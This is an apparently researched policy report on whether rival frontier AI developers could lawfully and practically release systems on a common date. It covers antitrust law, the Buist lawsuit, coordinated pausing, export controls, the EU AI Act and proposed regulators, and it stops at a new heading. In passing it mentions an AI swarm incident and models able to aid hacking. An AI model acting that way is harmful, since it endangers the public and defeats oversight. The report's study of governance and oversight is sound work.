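Rival AI companies already release systems on the same day. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, within minutes of each other according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the same date for Anthropic's model, and Goldman (2026) covered OpenAI's that afternoon in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, reports that on 22 September Anthropic released a model priced 20% below its predecessor, and minutes later OpenAI released two at half the price of their predecessors. In April, the two companies' releases had been a week apart (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026).

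These shared-date releases look like products of rivalry. Goldman reports that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding, which suggests that the companies had not planned to release together. The pace of releases did not slow either. Claude Opus 4.6 came only ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, expected that interval to become normal and then to shrink. Terms of access also differed, since OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.3-Codex only within its coding product. The releases do show that holding a finished system for a short time is practical, because OpenAI could not have prepared two models and their prices in a few minutes.

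Qi treats clusters of releases as confirmation of the model. Qi says four frontier releases in November 2025 fell within six days, but the dates given run from 12 to 24 November. The corrected model implies that the second firm should hold back, so the clusters are better evidence that companies care about things the model omits, such as publicity.

A famous planned tie is the announcement of the first draft of the human genome on 26 June 2000. A publicly funded international project, led by Francis Collins, and Craig Venter's company Celera had been competing openly and often bitterly. Talks between them broke down as late as that March, according to *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020), an editorial in *Nature*. *White House Press Briefing* (2000) reports that in late April Collins telephoned Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy, who brought the two men together at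 his house for beer and pizza. They met four times, beginning on 7 May, and seven weeks after the first meeting they announced their results together alongside President Clinton.

The agreement worked partly because the milestone was flexible. Collins said that the public genome project had a working draft and that finishing it would take most of another two years. He also said that assembly had gone on "particularly vigorously in the last month", which suggests, but does not prove, that the date hurried the slower team. BioProcess Online's *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (2000) put the public project months to years behind Celera, but noted that Celera had relied on the project's data. If that is roughly right, Celera agreed to share the credit with a team that was behind it.

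The public genome project and Celera shared an announcement date but held back very little. The public project already posted its data online every 24 hours, and Celera was already selling subscriptions to its own. Neither lost income by waiting, and nobody feared that a genome sequence would do harm if it came out a month early. AI developers would have to give up much more. The precedent does show that a trusted go-between can get two hostile rivals to agree to a tie in a few weeks, though there were only two of them and a president wanted the quarrel to end.

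Computer security is a closer parallel, because companies in that field routinely agree to keep a flaw secret until all of them have repairs ready. In 2017, Google researchers discovered that attackers could exploit the way most modern processors work to read passwords and other protected data. The flaws, known as Spectre and Meltdown, affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM. The companies prepared their repairs in secret and agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018. Google published *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) six days early, on 3 January, explaining that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks. Out-Law News' *Security flaws found in 'most' modern computer processors* names the technology site The Register as one source of those reports.

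This agreement held for months among direct competitors, and broke because of people who had never joined it. The early disclosure did limited damage, since most of Google's products were already protected. AI developers would find a shared date harder to keep, because a developer that releases early gains customers. A chip maker that disclosed the flaws early would have exposed its own customers to attack, so each company wanted to wait as long as the others did.

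A leak would also be harder to handle than it was with the processors, when every company could respond to the news by publishing the repairs it had. If one AI developer's system leaked three weeks before the common date, its rivals would have to choose between releasing systems they had not finished testing and letting the leaked one go without competition. Developers would do better to agree in advance which to do, because each would be tempted to decide in its own favour once a leak happened.

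## Whether developers can lawfully agree on release dates

Clauses about leaks, latecomers and cheating are of little use unless competitors can lawfully agree on when to sell their products, and in the United States they usually cannot. In 2026 the leading AI companies talked a good deal about slowing down together. Four of them faced an antitrust suit over this talk, although none of their statements described here set a release date.

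### What rival developers promised in 2026

The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. They commit no company to anything and mention releases only in passing, as something that others already monitor. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Lawyers would worry much more about that suggestion than about the petition, because American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for something.

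Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the swarm behind the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
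2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's version of pacing does not require a halt to training, but it does require outsiders to confirm that a company has spent enough time on safety. Companies could follow the whole plan and still release their systems months apart. The plan's third step comes closest to addressing releases. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States and its adversaries might agree to test models before release, though he expects this to be harder than banning a few obviously dangerous uses.

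*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other companies' leaders answered within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but wrote that the details still needed work. Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Such evaluators could help verify a shared release date, but nobody has asked them to.

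In the most recent joint step, a statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December, the companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had already reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They promised to add more safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks, and to move their own systems to newer encryption by the middle of 2027. They had consulted the government about when to disclose the weaknesses and their response, which makes the statement a little like the agreed disclosure of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, but it gives no release date for any model.

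Government officials seem to have wanted more than the companies offered. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. It also says that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it is unclear why officials keep this closer regulation out of public view. If that is right, officials have affected release dates more than any agreement between rivals has.

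### The four versions of Coordinated Pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, predates all of these statements and contains the most detailed scheme for stopping together. It proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, the other developers hear about the failure, and those working on similar models pause too. The developers then study the dangerous capability, put precautions in place, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

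Alaga and Schuett describe four arrangements for pausing, which differ in what makes a developer pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses how much each would expose developers to antitrust law. The last column of the table below adds the nearest equivalent for release dates.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk | Equivalent for release dates |
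|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, since each developer decides for itself | Each developer announces its own waiting period |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | High | The developers sign up to one date |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that all of them use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious | The auditor tests every system and sets the date |
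| Legal requirement | A statute | Low, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | The government sets the date |

Of the options in the table, voluntary pausing is lawful because nobody has promised anything, but for the same reason a developer has little assurance that its rivals will stop when it does. A direct agreement provides more assurance but carries much more legal risk. Sharing one auditor avoids a contract between rivals, but Felstead points out that one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market, as a direct agreement would.

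A common release date is also harder to defend than any of the four versions, because it would hold back even a system that had passed every test if a rival had not finished its own. Developers start a coordinated pause because a test has revealed something dangerous, and they end it when somebody has dealt with the danger.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

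Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. The defendants cannot argue that it did more good than harm. Courts apply this rule to agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, because such agreements rarely help anyone but the companies that make them.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, usually because they cannot prove the harm, so the outcome depends heavily on which standard a court applies.

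The penalties are severe. A successful private plaintiff recovers three times the loss. Suppose an agreement delays a new system by six months, and the system would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers. They lose $300 million, and the damages come to $900 million. Any one member of the agreement can be liable for the whole amount, which might well deter a small developer from joining. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it normally reserves them for clear-cut cartels.

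*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it very difficult for developers to defend such an agreement by arguing that they waited for safety's sake. The society's ethical code forbade engineers to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. Without considering whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason concerns effects on competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. A defence that rests on competition itself being harmful therefore fails, however serious the harm. The Court added that making exceptions for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

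Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. The size of the harm may distinguish AI from engineering. The harm to non-customers is a weaker argument, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

### Applying the law to a common release date

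Suppose again that one company finishes its system in March, a rival finishes a similar one in August, and both have agreed to release on 1 September.

A plaintiff could easily prove that an agreement existed, because the companies would have a document naming the release date, a way to check compliance, and penalties for releasing early. These features make the arrangement work, but they are also evidence that it exists, as Felstead observes of pauses.

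Leaving out the document would not necessarily help. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain had sent several film distributors the same letter, which named every recipient and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors went along with its main demands. The Supreme Court held that a distributor could join a conspiracy by taking part in a plan that it knew depended on the others taking part too. An AI company that publicly offers to wait if its rivals wait, and whose rivals then wait, should therefore be careful. Anthropic has already moved toward such an offer. Felstead quotes its policy institute as expecting the company to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

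Section 1 does not apply to rivals that choose the same release date merely by watching one another, because they have made no agreement. The releases by Anthropic and OpenAI within minutes of each other were presumably lawful for this reason. The same timing could expose developers to liability if they arranged it together.

The plaintiff would next argue that the agreement limits output, because for almost six months customers cannot buy a system that its owner would otherwise have sold. The companies could reply that they had agreed only on timing and remained free to set prices and sell as much as they liked. Courts have been skeptical of this argument. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, challenged Detroit car dealers who had agreed to close on Saturdays and most weekday evenings. An appeals court agreed that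 limiting opening hours was an unreasonable restraint of trade, although it did not call it illegal per se.

In an even closer case, the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association in 1969, alleging that they had agreed to install new anti-pollution equipment only on a uniform date. The companies settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. The case also differs morally, since the carmakers were accused of delaying something that protected the public. But the department's legal theory was that competitors may not agree on when a new technology reaches customers, and developers who set a common release date would be doing exactly that.

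A court still might not treat the agreed date as illegal per se. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's warning about output limits from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, but the Court went on to apply the rule of reason in that case because sports teams have to agree on some things in order to play at all. AI developers have no such need, since each can sell its system without help from the others. They would have a stronger case if they attached the date to a project that does need cooperation. If several developers tested one another's systems for 30 days, a promise not to release during that time might count as a reasonable part of the project. A six-month wait would be much harder to justify this way.

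If a court did apply the rule of reason, the companies would need to identify a benefit to competition. Fewer accidents would probably not count after *Professional Engineers*. The companies could argue that longer testing improves their products by removing faults, but the engineers also argued that their rule protected quality, and they lost. A plaintiff could also answer that each company is free to test for longer by itself.

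The policy's aim of holding back the leader would weaken the developers' legal case, because under antitrust law, pulling ahead by finishing first is how competition is supposed to work. Developers could argue that restraining the leader now preserves competition later, since a runaway leader would leave no rivals. This argument is coherent and may be true, but to accept it, a court would have to predict that one company would otherwise dominate, and then approve an agreement among its competitors to prevent that. Judges are likely to leave that sort of decision to Congress.

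Stronger versions of the policy are probably harder to defend legally than an agreement on release dates alone. A capability ceiling is an agreement among competitors about how good their products may be. Closing the leader's advantage would require a ceiling on internal systems, which would restrict research as well. Having deployed systems check one another would not restrict any company's sales and carries less legal risk, provided the companies do not use the checks to learn about one another's unreleased products and plans.

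A promise not to compete can raise antitrust problems even if it sets no release date. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a clause in OpenAI's charter in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. This is probably harmless as a promise by one company, but once the rival accepted the help, the two would have an agreement under which OpenAI kept its own product off the market. The agreement would also produce a single leading project, which is the opposite of what simultaneous deployment is meant to achieve.

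### Why joint testing is easier to defend

Joint testing gives each company more information without limiting what it sells. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, but neither promised to withhold a model that did badly. A plaintiff would struggle to show that this harmed competition, and even a sceptical judge would recognise the benefit of better products from companies that still compete.

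Felstead notes that the exercise covered only models that were already public, and suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because the developer could still fix what the tests found. But each company would also learn what its rival was about to sell and roughly when. The companies could then adjust their launches to each other without discussing a date, and a plaintiff could use the exchange of information as evidence of coordination. An independent tester that received every model, and told each developer only about its own, would remove most of this risk.

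In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, which would reduce $900 million to $300 million in the invented example. Felstead thinks that well-designed safety collaborations could qualify. An agreement on release dates could not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

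Joint testing might find faults in every system before release, but it would not replace a common release date, because the first developer to pass would still be free to release before the others.

### European competition law

American companies that delayed sales in Europe would also have to comply with EU law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly covers agreements that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the agreement.

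However, article 101 contains an exception that the Sherman Act lacks. Companies may restrict competition if their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2000 the Commission relied on this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines, and it counted the environmental benefit to society in their favour. The Commission would therefore be more receptive to a safety argument than an American court would, but developers would still have to prove that nothing less restrictive than a shared release date would work. Joint testing again seems legally safer, since Felstead notes that the EU looks most favourably on research partners who contribute complementary skills or assets.

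### The suit against the four companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They want treble damages and an injunction.

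*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that its joint work with those two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

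The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement among the companies to slow down together. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies have good answers to much of this. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. The leaders publicly agreed that the frontier needs pacing, but none of their replies named a rate, a date or a model, and Hassabis's remark about details suggests that there were no terms to accept. Lehane's confirmation is more damaging because it shows direct contact, but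 Stan reports nothing about what the companies settled, and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the participants. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, and the price cuts that came with Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases four days after the suit suggest that those companies were not holding back.

No ruling, dismissal or settlement had been announced by early December, and the suit may well fail. A real agreement on release dates would be much easier to challenge, because it would contain the definite terms missing in this case.

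### The argument over an exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. By calling this "moat-digging", the administration accused the companies of using safety to keep competitors out. Amodei's essay had asked for a much narrower waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation.

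According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned whether companies are sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. A company could sincerely make both requests if it wants binding rules but does not expect them soon, and wants a private agreement in the meantime. But a company that only wanted less competition would make the same requests, so regulators cannot judge a company's motives from the requests alone.

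Criticism has come from both the right and the left. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out ever giving such powerful companies an exemption, and that President Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the left-leaning *Washington Monthly*, dismisses the request as a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but companies that slow down together invite the kind of suit that followed within a week.

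The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is the most useful survey of expert opinion because it asked specifically about competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. It offered antitrust specialists two positions: that existing law can already separate genuine safety cooperation from cartels, or that companies need an exemption or official guidance.

Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions promptly, and noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Of the two who saw no need for special treatment, one preferred regulation in advance and the other suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law. At least one respondent would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

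Another respondent objected that the first position implies agencies and courts could weigh lost competition against gains in safety. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, the respondent said, and agencies and courts have no expertise in it. If they could do it for safety, they could do it for any fashionable social goal. This seems to be the strongest argument against relying on existing law for a common release date. A court that accepted it could approve joint tests or shared standards, which can help competition, but could not approve a delay whose only benefit was safety.

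The Chamber represents businesses and doesn't name the respondents it quotes, so their answers are not a reliable measure of what the profession thinks. The answers do suggest that people who agree about the law can disagree about what to do. Almost all the respondents take the legal risk seriously, but very few want Congress to remove it.

### Ways to make an agreement lawful

The remedies differ mainly in whom they would stop from suing.

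| Remedy | Who has to act | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | They state whether they intend to sue | No direct effect |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | They explain how they would judge an agreement | No direct effect, though courts may take note |
| Wider research statute | Congress | The rule of reason applies | The rule of reason applies, and damages may be limited |
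| Exemption | Congress | They cannot sue over conduct it covers | Customers cannot sue over conduct it covers |
| Binding order | Congress, or an agency that it empowers | Obeying the order is not a conspiracy | Obeying the order is not a conspiracy |

A business review letter is the quickest option. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent health-related requests within a week. But the department can change its position, and a letter does not bind customers or state attorneys general, who can still sue. The *Buist* plaintiffs could have brought the same case even if the companies had held such a letter.

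General guidelines would help more companies, but would not bind anyone outside the agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead points out that Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may welcome new guidelines even if he distrusts an exemption. The agencies opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026. In its response, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that collaboration in AI can promote competition, and that the test should be whether it reduces consumer welfare, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint research would probably pass this test, but a common release date would probably fail it, even though the test is fairly generous.

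One of Felstead's two proposals for Congress is to amend the research statute to cover restrictions on output, if companies can show that these reduce a risk and if the process is open, temporary and subject to review. He would allow the restrictions only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The amendment would suit *Coordinated Pausing* well. It might not cover a common release date unless the companies tied the date to test results, because the date would otherwise apply whether or not anyone had found a danger.

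His other proposal follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. An equivalent for AI would let developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would reduce the legal risk of joint testing but would not protect an agreement to delay release.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress designed the act largely to increase production, so it is a doubtful basis for holding products back. Using it this way would also require a president who wanted AI companies to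 wait.

A binding order, such as a statute requiring every developer to hold its system until a given date, would avoid the problem because the developers would have nothing to agree on. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but also the least likely to happen soon. The June 2026 executive order would not be enough because it creates no mandatory licensing.

An informal request from an official is not an order. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had coordinated purchases to raise petrol prices argued that government officials had known about the programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant immunity by tacit approval. In the kind of quiet intervention that VandeHei describes, an official might separately ask OpenAI and Anthropic to hold a model until 1 September. If each decided to comply, they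 would have made no agreement with each other. They would have made one if they worked out the date between themselves and the official tacitly approved it.

Companies may lawfully join in asking the government for an order, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when its aim is to restrict competition. Developers who want a common release date could therefore campaign together for a law that lets an agency set one. The agency would have to collect each company's plans in confidence and choose the date itself. If the companies negotiated the date among themselves and only asked the agency to approve it, they would face the same antitrust risk as if they had agreed without the agency.

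## Who could enforce a common release, and how

A law that let an agency set the release date would deal with the antitrust problem, but the agency would still have to find out what each developer had built and stop those that finished early from using it. The American government and the European Commission both gained or improvised some of the necessary powers in 2026. Neither has tried to coordinate rivals' releases, although one American intervention brought two of them slightly closer together.

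### What an enforcer would have to do

Suppose again that one company finishes its system in March, a rival finishes a similar one in August, and both must release on 1 September. The enforcer would have to:

1. decide which systems the rule covers, before anyone releases them
2. measure whether the covered systems are comparable
3. hold the March system until September, inside the company as well as outside it if the lead is not to widen
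4. test every system
5. release the systems that pass on the same day
6. punish a developer that releases early or hides a stronger system.

Regulators of other products do some of this routinely. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs need approval, reviews the evidence for each and acts against companies that sell without approval. But it does not hold back a good drug until a competitor's is ready, so an AI enforcer would have little to copy for the second, third and fifth steps.

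Testing is also harder when everyone submits at once. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If one team needs 30 days to test a system, it can handle five that arrive a month apart, but five that arrive together need either five teams or five months. Khan examines a blueprint for federal law, published by OpenAI in June, that would require government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the evaluator had enough staff to keep up. Keeping up would be hardest with a common release date.

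The enforcer also needs a rule for what to do when a system fails its safety tests. If each of four systems independently has a 90% chance of passing, all four pass only 66% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, the enforcer must either release only the systems that passed or hold them back because another failed.

### What the American government has done

The executive order of June 2026 provides for the first step and part of the fourth. Under its text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous for some other reason would not qualify. The government's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, whom it helps to choose, rather than before release to the public.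 The order therefore plans for staggered access, which suits cyber defence but is almost the opposite of a simultaneous release.

The order is voluntary. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), it is a scaled-back version of a draft that President Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the order creates significant mechanisms although it is voluntary, and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier systems before deployment.

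Ten days after signing the order, the administration found a way to compel a developer through export controls. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

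Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way. Two weeks later the department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models.

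The government next asked OpenAI to limit a release, and on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Officials had decided that the system had capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

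These interventions happened to bring the two companies' release dates closer. Without them, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would have become generally available 17 days apart, on 9 and 26 June. Instead, Fable 5 returned around 1 July and GPT-5.6 got clearance about a week later. Officials seem to have been reacting to each model's hacking capabilities, and there is no sign that they wanted the dates to match. Anthropic's customers had also already used Fable 5 for three days. Still, within a month the government had compared two rivals' systems and held both, without a new statute.

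Export controls would be a poor tool for enforcing a common release date. They restrict use by foreigners, so a company that could verify its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans. The government would also have to argue that a system released early was a security risk, even if the only objection to it was that a rival's system was unfinished. And the June directive left American staff free to use the models for research, which is how a company would extend its lead while its system was held back from release.

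After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It hoped this would become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry", according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed something softer, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors.

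The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as more or less finished. Neither report of the accord mentions release dates. The outside auditors could in principle confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed date. The signatories agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, but agreeing on a release date at one of those meetings would carry the antitrust risk already described.

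### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has clearer legal authority. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, and a developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing early might decide to pay it. The power to take a model off the market therefore matters more than the fine, but it applies only in the EU. If the Commission held the March system until September, Americans could use it all summer while Europeans waited, and the company's lead would still grow. The Act also lets the Commission act against a model only if it breaks the rules or poses a serious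 risk, not merely because it is ahead of its competitors. The Commission has not used these powers to set a common release date, and it would probably need a new law to do so.

### Three proposed regulators

The heads of the three leading developers each published a plan for regulation last summer or shortly before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* likens each plan to an existing body. Demis Hassabis wants something like FINRA, the private organisation that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The industry would fund it, and developers would submit to reviews before release, voluntarily at first and perhaps later as a condition of sale. Sam Altman prefers an international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance. Dario Amodei proposes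 a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the start.

The review body Hassabis proposed could enforce a common release date by holding one review period each quarter, with a shared release date at the end. This would be a fairly small change from separate 30-day reviews, which would leave releases as far apart as before. Two systems finished a month apart, at a random point in the calendar, would share a release date two-thirds of the time. Developers would wait six weeks on average, plus the review. The leader's wait would be tolerable, but systems finished three months apart would never share a date, and nobody would check whether systems released together were equally strong.

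Amodei's plan became more ambitious in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The agency could block a training run as well as a release. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter commentary, reasonably calls the combination close to a licence to train. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Whoever enforced a common release date could not allow that, because a state with a longer review would have a later release.

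The speed limit matters most for a common release. It would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which safety and security staff may still use the model. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If the first company finished its system on 1 March, a 14-day wait would end on 15 March and a 90-day wait on 30 May. Either would leave the company at least three months to use the system for research before the common release on 1 September. To stop the company's lead from widening, the wait would have to last until the release date.

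Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it has better programs for catching misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These steps show that a leading company will accept some delay without a promise from its rivals, but Amodei describes them as experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

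Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards prove effective. This amounts to a capability ceiling and comes closer to simultaneous deployment than anything in Amodei's plan. But Parekh points out that the essay gives government no role and describes no enforcement.

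The table compares these arrangements on the step that other regulators have least experience with, holding back a finished system.

| Arrangement | Can it hold a finished system off the market? | Can it limit use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | No |
| Export controls | Yes, for foreign users | For foreign employees |
| White House accord | No | No, companies promise to control themselves |
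| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | Disputed |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | No | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Only if its reviews become compulsory | No, the reviews concern release |
| Amodei's proposed agency | Yes | Yes, including training |

### Checking what a company has

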